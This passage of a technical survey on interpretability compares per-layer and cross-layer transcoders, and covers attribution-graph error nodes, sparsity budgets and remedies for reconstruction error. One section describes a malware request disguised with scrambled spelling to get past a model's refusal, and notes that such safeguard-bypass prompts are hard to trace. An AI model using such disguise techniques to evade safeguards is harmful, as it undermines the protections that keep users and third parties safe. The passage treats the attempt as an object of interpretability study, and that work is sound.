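|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| 4B | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| 8B | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| 14B | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

On the 0.6B model, the replacement model and the original would have disagreed on just two prompts out of 150.

Better transcoders probably don't explain the gap. The 0.6B model has 28 layers, so its PLTs have about 4.6 million features in total, less than half as many as the 18L CLT. PLTs also did worse than CLTs in the test that produced the 50% figure.

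The prompts may explain some of it. Mao and colleagues' prompts end partway through a line of structured output, where the model has to supply the content. In the managing stage, only four continuations are valid (ADD, UPDATE, DELETE and NONE), so the replacement model has fewer ways to go wrong. Mao and colleagues don't say how they chose the prompts for this test or whether they removed those on which the model was very confident.

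Another possible explanation is that they added the reconstruction errors back. They describe the test as a comparison with "the replacement model" and do not say whether it included these errors. For their circuits, they used the local replacement model, which includes them. If they also used it for the fidelity test, its predictions would have matched the original model's, apart from rounding, no matter how poor the transcoders were.

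The size of the KL divergences fits this explanation. Mao and colleagues ran all their experiments in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If the logits fall in that range, rounding alone could produce a KL divergence of up to about 0.001, and the reported values are of that order. The sparser transcoders, on the 0.6B and 14B models, also did as well as or better than the denser ones on the 4B and 8B models, which is odd because fewer active features usually mean larger errors. This comparison is weak evidence, though, because the transcoders were trained on different models.

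In the 0.6B model, switching off the main features in the managing circuit changed the model's predictions, but doing the same in the writing and reading circuits had no detectable effect. Mao and colleagues infer that the small model lacks writing and reading circuits, and cite the 98.7% agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the cause. If the error terms were present, that agreement is no evidence of the transcoders' quality, and the missing circuits could lie in the error nodes.

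Until someone repeats the test with the error terms explicitly removed, the 50% figure is the better guide to how an uncorrected replacement model performs on moderately difficult tokens. But it applies to a single research model, and we can infer little from it about the average token of ordinary text, which would probably be easier.

### The share of influence that comes from error nodes

For attribution graphs, Ameisen and colleagues list these scores:

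| Replacement model for 18L | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT, 10 million features | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| PLTs, 10 million features | 0.37 | 0.78 |

These scores come from two example graphs of a single prompt, labelled "uspto-telephone", which Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative. They pruned both graphs for display and do not state whether the scores refer to the pruned or the full versions. They show averages over their pretraining prompts in a separate chart of unpruned graphs. In that chart, moving from PLTs to CLTs gave the biggest improvement, while adding features gave large but diminishing returns.

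The PLT graph loses more to error than the CLT graph (63% versus 39%), mainly because its paths are longer. Error makes up almost the same share of the weighted direct input in both graphs, 22% for the PLTs and 20% for the CLT. Dividing the total share lost to error by the share lost per step gives a path length of about two steps back to the prompt for the CLT (0.39 / 0.20) and nearly three for the PLTs (0.63 / 0.22).

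Zhuo and colleagues report averages for CLTs on a larger, open model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They scored graphs for the same 100 prompts with every CLT, choosing prompts that excluded easy predictions. The model had to predict the next token correctly, but with a probability below about 82%. That token also had to make up less than one in 10,000 tokens of the pretraining text and could not have appeared earlier in the prompt. The CLTs' average replacement scores ranged from 0.577 to 0.617, so error nodes supplied 38% to 42% of the influence on the output. Average completeness scores ranged from 0.889 to 0.902.

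### Pooling the sparsity budget across layers

The four CLTs in this comparison differ in the rule that determines which features may be active. All four have 32,768 features in each of the model's 36 layers, and Zhuo and colleagues trained all of them on 3.2 billion tokens.

The simplest method, Per-Layer TopK, keeps the 10 strongest features in every layer and sets the rest to zero. It is a CLT, not a per-layer transcoder, so its features can write to later layers. "Per-layer" in the name refers only to the limit on active features, which applies to each layer separately.

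Zhuo and colleagues propose Cross-Layer TopK, which has the same total budget of 360 features per token but lets all the layers compete for it. Each feature gets a score equal to its activation times the size of everything it would write:

$$s_i^\ell = \max(z_i^\ell, 0)\,\left\|\left[W_{dec,i}^{\ell \to \ell};\; W_{dec,i}^{\ell \to \ell+1};\; \ldots;\; W_{dec,i}^{\ell \to L}\right]\right\|_2$$

Here $z_i^\ell$ is the value of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$ before selection, and the brackets denote the concatenation of its decoder vectors for all the layers it writes to. A feature with activation 2 and a combined decoder norm of 3 scores 6, so it outranks a feature with activation 4 and a norm of 1. The method keeps the 360 features with the highest scores, regardless of layer, and leaves their activations unchanged. A token could in principle have 30 active features in one layer and none in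 another.

Cross-Layer BatchTopK selects features across a whole training batch and later switches to fixed thresholds. The fourth CLT uses JumpReLU, with a penalty for deviating from a target L0. Zhuo and colleagues set the target at 360, but the penalty weakens as L0 approaches the target, and L0 stalled at 452.

| Training method | L0 over all layers | FVU | Dead features | Replacement score | Completeness score |
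|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK, fixed thresholds | 289 | 29.04% | Not reported | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

A dead feature here is one that did not activate at all during the last 250 training steps, or about 8.2 million tokens.

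Pooling the budget improved every score relative to Per-Layer TopK at the same L0. FVU fell by only 0.57 percentage points, while the replacement score rose by 0.04. Even in the best of the four CLTs, well over a third of the influence comes from error nodes.

Zhuo and colleagues attribute JumpReLU's second-best replacement score to its larger number of active features (L0), but L0 can't be the whole explanation. BatchTopK has 71 fewer active features per token than Per-Layer TopK and a higher FVU, yet its replacement score is almost identical. Per-Layer TopK is the only one of the four methods that can't shift active features from one layer to another. FVU weights all layers equally, whereas the replacement score depends on the layers that influence the output, so a CLT could improve its replacement score by using more of its features in those layers. To separate the effect of the number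 of active features from the effect of their distribution across layers, researchers would have to train a JumpReLU CLT with an L0 of 360.

JumpReLU's poor FVU may also result more from this training run than from JumpReLU itself. The JumpReLU CLT had only about 690,000 features in use because 41% of its features were dead, while the TopK versions had more than 1.1 million in use. Ameisen and colleagues used a different sparsity penalty and found that JumpReLU slightly outperformed the alternatives they tried. Lindsey and colleagues also got their best CLTs for GPT-2 with JumpReLU, although they warn that it needs more tuning than TopK.

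### Where in the model the error lies

The CLT trained with Per-Layer TopK had an FVU of 5–12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, around 25% in most of the late layers, and under 4% in the last layer. A circuit that runs through the middle of the model therefore passes through layers where the features reconstruct less than 60% of the variance.

A pooled budget lets a CLT use different numbers of features in different layers. Cross-Layer TopK assigned 12 to 14 features per token to most of layers 10 to 22, with a peak of 14.36 in layer 16, and fewer toward the end of the model, down to 0.90 in layer 36. Between layers 5 and 27, layers that were harder to reconstruct, as measured by their FVU under the fixed budget, received more features (a correlation of 0.85). JumpReLU's allocation was similar but varied much more, from 1.35 features in one layer to 28.49 in another.

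The early layers are an exception. Layer 3 received 13.8 features although it is easy to reconstruct, because an early feature can contribute to the output of every later layer but counts only once toward the budget. The last layers need few features of their own, since features from earlier layers reconstruct much of their output.

Redistributing the features lowered FVU in layers 15 to 19 by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points, so these layers remained the worst reconstructed. In total, 27 layers improved and the last nine got worse, by as much as 2.2 points in layer 35. A bigger dictionary or budget would help slowly, since doubling either one lowered the average FVU by only about a tenth.

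### Open transcoder releases

Draye and colleagues report the highest published graph scores. Their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B reached a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95. The replacement score implies that error nodes supply about 20% of the influence on the output, half as much as in the graphs of Qwen3-8B-Base.

These scores don't show that the CLTs are twice as good, because the models differ and the prompts may too. GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B are much smaller than Qwen3-8B-Base. Draye and colleagues don't describe the prompts behind their scores, but they do show one GPT-2 graph, with a replacement score of 0.77, for the prompt *The opposite of "large" is*. This prompt is short and has an obvious kind of answer, unlike the filtered prompts that Zhuo and colleagues used. Draye and colleagues also tried training directly for a high replacement score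 instead of low reconstruction error, but the results were unstable and noisy.

Lindsey and colleagues compared many kinds of transcoder on GPT-2, using 260 hand-picked prompts. CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than PLTs at the same L0, even when both had about the same number of parameters. The researchers describe PLTs as "not dramatically worse", although the gap between 0.61 and 0.37 in the 18L example might suggest a harsher verdict.

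They also found that some of the error is avoidable, because it comes from making the transcoder sparser than the graph requires. A researcher can get a small graph by training a very sparse transcoder or by training a denser one and pruning its graphs. For a given final size, combining the two preserved more of the computation than sparse training alone. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the best L0 during training is about 5 to 10 times the number of features per token that the researcher wants to end up with. A transcoder's score therefore depends partly on how its makers planned to use it.

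*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes the collection of transcoders with the broadest choice of sparsity levels, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025. The collection covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The per-layer transcoders have a target L0 of 10 or 100 in each layer. CLTs are available only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, and have a target L0 of 50 or 150, apparently over all layers together.

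These settings make it easy to compare the two kinds unfairly. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so a full set of its PLTs activates about 260 or 2,600 features per token, while a CLT activates 50 or 150. If the denser PLTs left less error, that could be simply because they activate more features.

Users of the collection also need to know which transcoders were finetuned. McDougall and colleagues finetuned some of them on a mixture of reconstruction error and KL divergence, to preserve what matters for the model's predictions. On GPT-2, similar finetuning lowered KL divergence without raising the replacement score, so a low KL divergence for one of these transcoders would not show that its graphs have smaller error nodes.

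### How often the graphs are useful

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*, estimates that graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku provided satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried. The scores above don't measure how often a researcher learns something from a graph.

The method's inventors judged this rate themselves, on prompts they chose, so it could be quite different for someone else's prompts. Error nodes don't account for all of the other three quarters, since some graphs fail because the important step lies in the frozen attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues also stress that even their successful circuits describe only part of the computation.

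Lindsey and colleagues ran into the same problem when they rebuilt the method for smaller open models. They reproduced many of the original findings, but report that in many cases there were too many error nodes for them to trace the important circuits.

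## What do error nodes contain, and when do they hide the mechanism?

For any prompt, a researcher can compute the error vector at each layer and token exactly. The vector comes with no features or labels, though, so finding out what it contains takes further work. Researchers often call this unexplained part of a model "dark matter". The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term covers several quantities. It can mean the variance that a dictionary fails to reconstruct, the share of a graph's influence that passes through error nodes, or the share of prompts whose graphs don't give a satisfying explanation. These quantities can't be converted into one another.

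### What an error vector could contain

**Missing concepts.** Some concepts have no feature in the dictionary. Training favours common concepts because it minimises the average loss over tokens. If a concept occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens and adds a vector of squared length $c$ to the MLP's output, a feature for it can lower the average reconstruction loss by about $pc$. For a concept that occurs on one token in a thousand, with $c = 1$, the reduction is 0.001. For one that occurs on one token in ten million, with $c = 100$, it is only 0.00001, even though this concept changes the output much more when it occurs. Rare concepts also provide few examples to learn from. Zhuo and colleagues trained each of their CLTs on 3.2 billion tokens, in which a concept that occurs once per 100 million tokens would appear about 32 times.

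**Dense or curved structure.** An MLP's output may include structure that a few directions can't describe. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, model an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense component spread over many dimensions. Reconstructing the dense component would require many active features on every token, so with a sparsity penalty, training can reach a lower loss by leaving that component in the error. Similarly, if a model represents a character count as a position along a curve, feature directions can only approximate the curve piece by piece. More features give a closer fit, however, and Shi and colleagues note that curvature alone doesn't prove that some error must always remain.

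**Distortion by the sparsity penalty.** Even a correct feature can have the wrong activation. Suppose a feature's true activation is $a$ and its decoder direction has length 1. With a penalty proportional to the activation, training chooses the activation $z$ that minimises

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

For $a > \lambda/2$, the minimum is at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the feature always writes too little, an effect called shrinkage. The tanh penalty of Ameisen and colleagues levels off for large activations, so it should mostly shrink weak ones. Engels and colleagues found that even some recent SAEs, which are less prone to shrinkage than older ones, produced reconstructions that were about 10% too short.

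Shrinkage does little harm to an explanation because the error points along features already in the graph, so a reader sees the right features with somewhat too little weight. A missing concept is worse because the graph may have no node for a step the model takes.

### What Engels and colleagues found in SAE errors

Engels and colleagues tested whether a linear function of a model's activation $x$ can predict an SAE's error on $x$. They fitted linear regressions for SAEs on the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, then tested them on 97,000 held-out activations.

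The regressions explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. Separate regressions that predicted only the vector's squared length explained 70% to 95% of the variance in that quantity. The second result is less informative about the error's contents. If errors were always large on surnames and small on punctuation, but pointed in random directions, a regression could predict their length well without predicting their direction.

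Predicting the error vector is more informative, because missing features should leave a linear pattern in it. If an activation $x$ is a sum of nearly perpendicular feature directions and the SAE lacks some of them, the error is roughly the projection of $x$ onto the missing directions, which is a linear function of $x$. Engels and colleagues therefore suspected that the linearly predictable part of the error contains features the SAE has not yet learned, and that the rest is something else.

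Three of their results support this. As SAEs grew at a fixed sparsity, the predictable part shrank, but in the middle layers the remainder stayed a roughly constant share of the activation's variance. New SAEs trained on each part reconstructed the remainder less well (FVU 0.59) than the predictable part (FVU 0.54). Features learned from the remainder also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. The last two differences are small, so the two parts may overlap a good deal.

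Shi and colleagues caution that the percentages in the 15–72% range are unweighted averages of the explained variance across the coordinates of the error vector. If one coordinate had a variance of 99 and another a variance of 1, and the regression predicted the second perfectly but the first not at all, the average would be 50%, but the regression would explain only 1% of the total variance. The range therefore doesn't show that about half of the error is linear.

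### Why these results may not apply to transcoders

Unlike an SAE, a transcoder never receives the vector it has to reconstruct. Its error is $MLP(x) - TC(x)$, where $x$ is the MLP's input. If the transcoder lacks a concept that the MLP computes, the missing output is usually a nonlinear function of $x$. A linear regression on $x$ would leave that output in the unpredictable remainder, along with any noise the transcoder adds. A regression on the MLP's true output would be closer to the SAE test, because a missing output direction would again leave a linear pattern in the error.

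An SAE can also miss structure that a transcoder finds. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows this on a model whose MLP outputs are, by design, sparse sums of 8,192 known vectors. An SAE with 8,192 features could have represented these vectors exactly, but the average cosine similarity between the true vectors and their closest matches among the SAE's features was only 0.37 to 0.47. Transcoders did better on every measure and in every configuration, though the test favours them because the artificial MLP has the same form as a transcoder.

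### What happens when researchers remove the errors

If error vectors contained only noise, a model should work about as well without them. Marks and colleagues tested this on their SAE circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They measured how well a circuit $C$ reproduces the full model $M$ with a score they call faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m$ is the model's average preference for the correct verb form. The value $m(C)$ is measured with every node outside the circuit replaced by its average value, and $m(\emptyset)$ with every node replaced this way. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model.

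With error nodes included, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. Removing the residual-stream errors did more damage than removing only the attention and MLP errors, and it also lowered the best score any circuit could reach.

The difference makes sense because later layers read everything from the residual stream, whereas an MLP error affects only what one sublayer adds to it. Transcoder graphs have only MLP errors, so the milder result is more relevant to them. It is only partly reassuring, because the 18L replacement model, run without error vectors, matched the original model's top prediction on only half of the test prompts.

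Marks and colleagues also ran the opposite test, keeping every error node and removing features from the circuit. Removing only a few features eliminated the model's performance. In these circuits, the error nodes contributed to performance but weren't sufficient without the features.

*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a less encouraging result with transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. The researchers tried to find the features responsible for the target language in a translation task, but on some prompts they could switch off essentially all of the most active features without changing the output. They attribute this partly to relevant information in the error term. That is plausible, but weaker features or the attention layers could also have preserved the answer. Repeating the test with the error vectors removed as well would help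 separate these explanations.

If removing an error harms a model's predictions, the error may have contained a missing concept, or the removal may just have given later layers an input unlike any they normally receive. Engels and colleagues recount that Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE errors harmed a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size, but later studies found no such difference when the comparison used changes in the direction from one real activation to another. Engels and colleagues' own test suggests that both the linearly predictable part of the error and the remainder matter. Adding either part back to an SAE's reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to the part's size.

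### How error nodes hide a mechanism

A backward trace stops at an error node, so the graph shows which features the error excites or inhibits but not what produced it. Treating the error as a constant is also inaccurate once a researcher changes something upstream. In the SAE graphs of *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026), predictions of an intervention's effect were still wrong when they used the exact new feature values but kept the old errors.

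Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which error nodes completely obscure the mechanism. A user asks for malware, disguising the request with scrambled spelling and erratic capitals, and the model refuses. The graph shows refusal-related features at the end of the prompt, where the model's reply begins. But almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal features to their origin.

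Several explanations would fit this graph. The model might have reconstructed the scrambled words and identified the request as harmful. It might have reacted to one recognisable fragment, or to the odd spelling itself, which could suggest an attempt to get around its safeguards. How the model would treat a harmless request in the same style depends on which explanation is right, and we can't determine that from the graph.

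Ameisen and colleagues say that so many errors are unsurprising here because the prompt is unlike typical text. A transcoder learns from the MLP inputs that ordinary text produces. Scrambled spelling probably splits words into unusual tokens, which produce MLP inputs that were rare in the transcoder's training and that it may approximate poorly. The original MLP may still handle these inputs well because its training set was usually much larger. The prompts that safety researchers most want to explain, such as attempts to bypass safeguards, can therefore be among the hardest to trace.

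Engels and colleagues found that the size of a small SAE's error on a token was a good predictor of the size of a larger SAE's error on the same token. If transcoders behave the same way, a larger dictionary would lower the average error, but much of the remaining error would fall on the same tokens.

### How to tell harmless errors from harmful ones

The replacement score measures the total influence of the error nodes but not where in the graph it occurs. Error does little harm when it consists of many small contributions from all over the graph, but more when it is concentrated at the step the researcher is trying to explain.

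Consider a made-up graph for the prompt "The capital of the country where Lake Balaton lies is". The researcher's explanation is that the model gets from Balaton to Hungary and from Hungary to Budapest. If each word is one token, a model with 17 MLP layers has 170 error nodes on this prompt. The table shows two ways in which they could share the same total influence on the answer:

| Location of the error nodes | Number of nodes | Influence if diffuse | Influence if concentrated |
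|---|---|---|---|
| "Balaton", layers 4–6 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| "is", last three layers | 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Everywhere else | 164 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Total | 170 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Both graphs have a replacement score of 0.60. In the diffuse case, the average node in the "everywhere else" row has an influence of about 0.002, and no single error is likely to hide a whole step. In the concentrated case, three-quarters of the error influence comes from one word, in the layers where the model would have to connect the lake with its country. The graph doesn't clearly show the step from Balaton to Hungary, though it may still show the step from Hungary to Budapest.

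A reader can make this check in any graph that includes its error nodes:

1. Take the influence of each error node on the output from the matrix $B$, using the unpruned graph. These values add up to 1 minus the replacement score.
2. Rank the nodes and add up their influence by token and by layer.
3. Compare the largest totals with the tokens and layers of the proposed explanation.
4. For each important feature, check what share of its own input comes from error nodes, and from which ones.

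The last step matters because a feature can depend heavily on an error even if the error has little influence on the output. In the example, the Hungary feature might get 70% of its input from errors at "Balaton" but contribute only a small part of the total influence on "Budapest". The errors would then rank low, even though the explanation depends on them.

An error's layer can also suggest what is missing. Large errors in early layers on an unusual word probably mean that the dictionary lacks features for that word. Large errors in the last layers at the final token more likely involve how the model turns a result it already has into a particular next token.

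Error influence may also help flag reasoning mistakes automatically. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) uses the total and average influence of error nodes, along with other graph statistics, to detect mistakes in a model's step-by-step reasoning. Given one wrong and one correct arithmetic step, the classifier ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 92% of the time, against 76% for the best method that did not use graphs. On school maths problems, the figures were 70% and 63%. Because the classifier used many statistics, these results don't show how much the error nodes contributed.

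### Remedies

**Larger dictionaries.** A larger dictionary should help most with missing concepts. Shi and colleagues give the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs of different widths $d$, for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B:

$$FVU = 0.186 + 2.708\, d^{-0.317}$$

According to this formula, expanding an SAE from 16,384 features to about a million would lower its FVU from 0.31 to 0.22. Halving the part of the error that depends on width takes about nine times as many features, and no width would bring the total FVU below 0.186. This floor is extrapolated beyond the SAEs the researchers measured, and a different training method might get below it. Published transcoder results also show diminishing returns from size, but a curve fitted to SAEs can't show where transcoders would level off.

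Another option is to train a second dictionary on the first one's error. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the two parts of the error and recovered 46% of the variance in the predictable part and 41% in the remainder, which gives a rough idea of the possible gain. But a second dictionary adds active features to every token, so a fair test would compare the pair with a single, larger dictionary that has the same total L0. For a transcoder, the second dictionary would have to predict the first one's error from the MLP's input, which may be harder.

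If the prompts of interest come from one field, a dictionary trained on text from that field can include more features for it. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on clinical text left smaller errors than general-purpose SAEs for the same model, Gemma 2 9B. A smaller share of the remaining error was linearly predictable, which is consistent with the specialised SAEs having learned features that the general ones lacked. Training on disguised requests might similarly help with those prompts, if researchers could collect enough of them.

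Engels and colleagues also kept an SAE's decoder directions fixed and used a slower search to choose the active features for each input. With the same number of active features, this lowered FVU by only 3–5% and barely changed the nonlinear part of the error, so poor feature selection explains little of that part.

The same researchers tried to predict an SAE's error from SAE reconstructions of earlier parts of the model. Their predictions explained between 6% and 10% of the error. In a circuit, such predictions could link part of an error node to earlier features, but most of the node would remain unexplained.

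Skip connections do something similar inside a transcoder. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports that skip connections improved the fit without lowering the features' interpretability scores. In a graph, however, they may do no more than let a trace continue from a late error node to an earlier one, which would be consistent with the unchanged replacement scores on GPT-2.

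**Finetuning on the model's output.** End-to-end finetuning did not raise replacement scores on GPT-2, so it seems more useful for addressing errors in an uncorrected replacement model than error nodes in a graph.

Researchers can also avoid error nodes by building the graph from the MLP's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this for Gemma 3 27B, on a short prompt designed to make the model express distress. They used a language model to select the candidate neurons related to apology or distress. Because they selected neurons by theme, the result shows that such neurons exist in the circuit but not how much of the behaviour they explain.

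Neurons are a weaker option when the graph has to be small. On 30 prompts, with 10 to 100 active units, graphs built from Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than graphs built from only the most active neurons. Graphs built from transcoders trained with TopK did not have higher scores than the neuron graphs, so whether a transcoder leaves less unexplained than the neurons it replaces depends on its training.

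## How do circuits from per-layer and cross-layer transcoders differ?

For the same prompt, a graph built from PLTs usually has longer paths than one built from a CLT. The PLT graph may repeat a concept at layer after layer, while the CLT graph shows it once, near the layer where it first appears. This makes the CLT graph easier to read, but it may also omit steps that the model takes.

### Why PLTs learn the same feature many times

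A concept that an early layer writes to the residual stream stays there, but it gets harder for later layers to read. In many models, the stream's size grows roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Heimersheim and Turner observed this in the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models, and Ameisen and colleagues found it in 18L. The model divides the stream by its size before each sublayer reads it, so older contributions shrink relative to newer ones.

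Suppose an early MLP writes a "Copenhagen" vector of length 1 into a stream of length 10. After normalisation, the vector has length 0.1. If the stream later grows to length 40, the normalised length falls to 0.025. To keep it at 0.1, the MLPs in between have to write another 3 units in the same direction. Ameisen and colleagues call this amplification.

A PLT feature writes only to its own layer, so every layer that amplifies "Copenhagen" needs its own Copenhagen feature. A CLT feature can read the concept once and write to all of those layers, using a different decoder vector for each. Training favours this arrangement because the sparsity penalty for an active feature has the same upper limit however many layers it writes to. Some CLT features write mainly to one or a few layers, others write strongly all the way to the last layer, and most fall in between.

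### The Copenhagen example

Ameisen and colleagues compare PLT and CLT graphs on the prompt *Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:*, which the model should complete with "Denmark". The PLT graph contains a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features. In the CLT graph, features at layer 1 replace the whole path. Layer 1 is the first layer of 18L with an MLP, so these features appear as early as possible.

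The shorter graph saves work because a researcher using the PLT graph has to inspect each of the seven features, decide that they mean the same thing, and merge them into a supernode. Draye and colleagues cite such duplicates as one reason attribution graphs can grow to hundreds of nodes.

Merging features afterwards does not help if one of them is missing, a problem Ameisen and colleagues call chain-breaking. Suppose the first layer writes 1 unit of "Copenhagen" and the next three layers add 1, 2 and 4 units, doubling the total each time. A Copenhagen feature in the fifth layer then reads 8 units. If the fourth layer's transcoder has no Copenhagen feature, its 4 units go into an error node, which supplies half of those 8 units. A researcher who follows the strongest edge backwards reaches the error node and has to stop. Weaker edges still lead directly to the features in the first three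 layers, but pruning may remove those edges.

The longer a chain of per-layer transcoder features is, the more likely it is that at least one is missing from the dictionary. If each of seven features had an independent 95% chance of being in the dictionary, all seven would be present only about 70% of the time. A CLT may need only one of the seven.

However, the CLT graph omits interactions that appear in the PLT graph, where the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce one another in later layers. Ameisen and colleagues concede that if the original model does the same, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

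If the reinforcement is real, weakening the Denmark signal halfway through the model should also weaken the Copenhagen signal in later layers. The CLT graph does not predict this, because a layer 1 feature's activation already determines what that feature writes to every later layer.

The PLT graph doesn't prove that the reinforcement exists, since PLTs can also learn a route that the model doesn't take. But PLTs are more constrained than a CLT. Each PLT has to compute its layer's output from that layer's input, as the original MLP does, so it can't produce layer 10's output from something it read at layer 1.

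### How path length affects the replacement score

To measure path length, Ameisen and colleagues use the normalised edge matrix $\hat{A}$ from which they compute the replacement score. The entry $(\hat{A}^i)_{t,e}$ is the total strength of all paths with exactly $i$ edges from token embedding $e$ to the logit $t$. Adding these up over the set of embeddings $E$, and dividing by the replacement score, gives the share of the prompt's influence that arrives in $i$ steps. The average path length is then

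$$\bar{n} = \frac{\sum_i i \sum_{e \in E} (\hat{A}^i)_{t,e}}{\sum_{e \in E} B_{t,e}}$$

In the earlier example with one token and two features, paths with two edges contribute 0.36 and the path with three edges contributes 0.24. The average path length is (2 × 0.36 + 3 × 0.24) / 0.60 = 2.4.

Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 for the 10-million-feature CLT and 3.7 for PLTs with the same number of features. A path with $n$ edges passes through $n - 1$ features, so a typical path from prompt to output includes one or two features in the CLT graph and two or three in the PLT graph.

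Longer paths lower the replacement score even when completeness stays the same, as in the earlier five-step chain that scored $0.9^5$. Raising each completeness score to the power of the average path length gives an estimate of the replacement score:

| | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness to the power of path length | 0.60 | 0.40 |
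| Reported replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The estimates come close to the reported scores, but the calculation is rough, and Ameisen and colleagues don't make it themselves. It assumes that every path has the average length and that every step loses the same share to error. It also combines figures from two prompts, since the path lengths come from graphs of a capital-city analogy and the scores come from graphs of a sentence in a patent document.

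The path lengths are also slightly higher than the estimates from the scores alone, which are about two and nearly three steps. Those estimates include traces that end early at an error node, while the path lengths cover only routes that reach the prompt.

By the same formula, if the PLT graph kept its completeness score of 0.78 but had the CLT's path length of 2.3, its estimated replacement score would be $0.78^{2.3}$, or 0.56. Shorter paths therefore account for 0.16 of the estimated gap of 0.20, and lower error at each step accounts for the other 0.04. Much of the CLT's advantage may come from having fewer steps at which a trace can run into an error node.

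A higher replacement score from shorter paths indicates better fidelity only if the model itself uses those paths. For example, a model might go from a token to feature A, then to feature B, then to the answer, with errors supplying 10% of the input at each step. A graph with all three steps has a replacement score of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. If a single CLT feature replaces both A and B, the graph has only two steps and the score rises to 0.81, even though the model still takes three.

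If B only amplified A, the shorter graph is a fair summary, and the PLT graph scored lower because the same concept's errors were counted twice. If B was a separate step, such as getting from a city to its country, the shorter graph scores higher because it leaves out part of the explanation. The replacement score is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to determine which graph is more faithful. Some evidence suggests that CLTs do omit real steps.

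### Do cross-layer decoders only amplify?

If CLTs only amplified features, much simpler connections between layers should work almost as well. Each feature could have a single decoder direction and write it to every later layer, with a different strength for each layer.

Lindsey and colleagues tried a similar design, giving each feature one set of decoder weights for all the layers it wrote to, plus learned scaling factors and offsets for each target layer. This did no better than another design that saves parameters, the incremental CLT, in which all features that write to a layer share that layer's decoders. At each layer, a feature's activity in an incremental CLT is the sum of what its encoders have detected in that layer and all earlier ones. Without a skip connection, incremental CLTs only matched PLTs with about the same number of parameters.

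These results suggest that full CLTs do more than repeat a fixed direction across layers, although a failed training run is weak evidence about the original model. The variation in direction might be faithful to the model, which could represent the same concept in different directions at different depths. It might also arise because the decoders write the results of later computations.

A third possibility is to add skip connections to a PLT. The linear map at each later layer then transforms what an earlier feature wrote, so that feature in effect has a decoder there too. If MLPs mostly pass features along in a roughly linear way, this should reproduce the benefit of a CLT with much less compute. However, PLTs with skip connections did worse than CLTs, even on Llama-3.2-1B, where the connections helped. Adding skip connections to incremental CLTs did make them perform as well as full CLTs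 of a similar size, a result that Lindsey and colleagues were still investigating. They list as an open question what cross-layer connections correspond to in the original model.

### What CLTs cost

For a model with $L$ layers, a CLT has roughly $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters as a set of PLTs with the same number of features. With encoders included, the CLT is about 5 times as large for the 17 MLP layers of 18L, and nearly 10 times as large for a model with 36 layers.

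A comparison at equal feature counts therefore favours the CLT. Ameisen and colleagues also compared the two at equal training compute and found that CLTs did better on some measures and about as well on others. They explain that a CLT needs far fewer features to reach a given level of performance, which makes up for the extra compute each one takes. This fits the Copenhagen example, where the PLTs used several features in different layers for what looks like one concept.

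Lindsey and colleagues matched PLTs and CLTs by parameter count on GPT-2, which has 12 layers. The PLTs had 131,072 features per layer and the CLTs had 32,768, which works out to about 3.1 million encoder and decoder vectors for the PLTs and 2.9 million for the CLTs. The CLTs therefore got higher replacement scores with a quarter as many features. But shorter paths alone could have raised those scores, so the scores don't show whether the CLTs represented the model's steps more accurately.

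Even with equal training compute, a CLT is less convenient to train than a set of PLTs. A researcher can train PLTs one layer at a time but has to train a whole CLT at once, and the memory for its decoders grows with the square of the number of layers. In the setup of Ameisen and colleagues, training a CLT also involves sending $L$ times as much data between processors. They estimate that training a CLT for Gemma 2 2B, with 2 million features and 1 billion tokens, would take about 210 hours on one H100. For Gemma 2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 3,844 hours.

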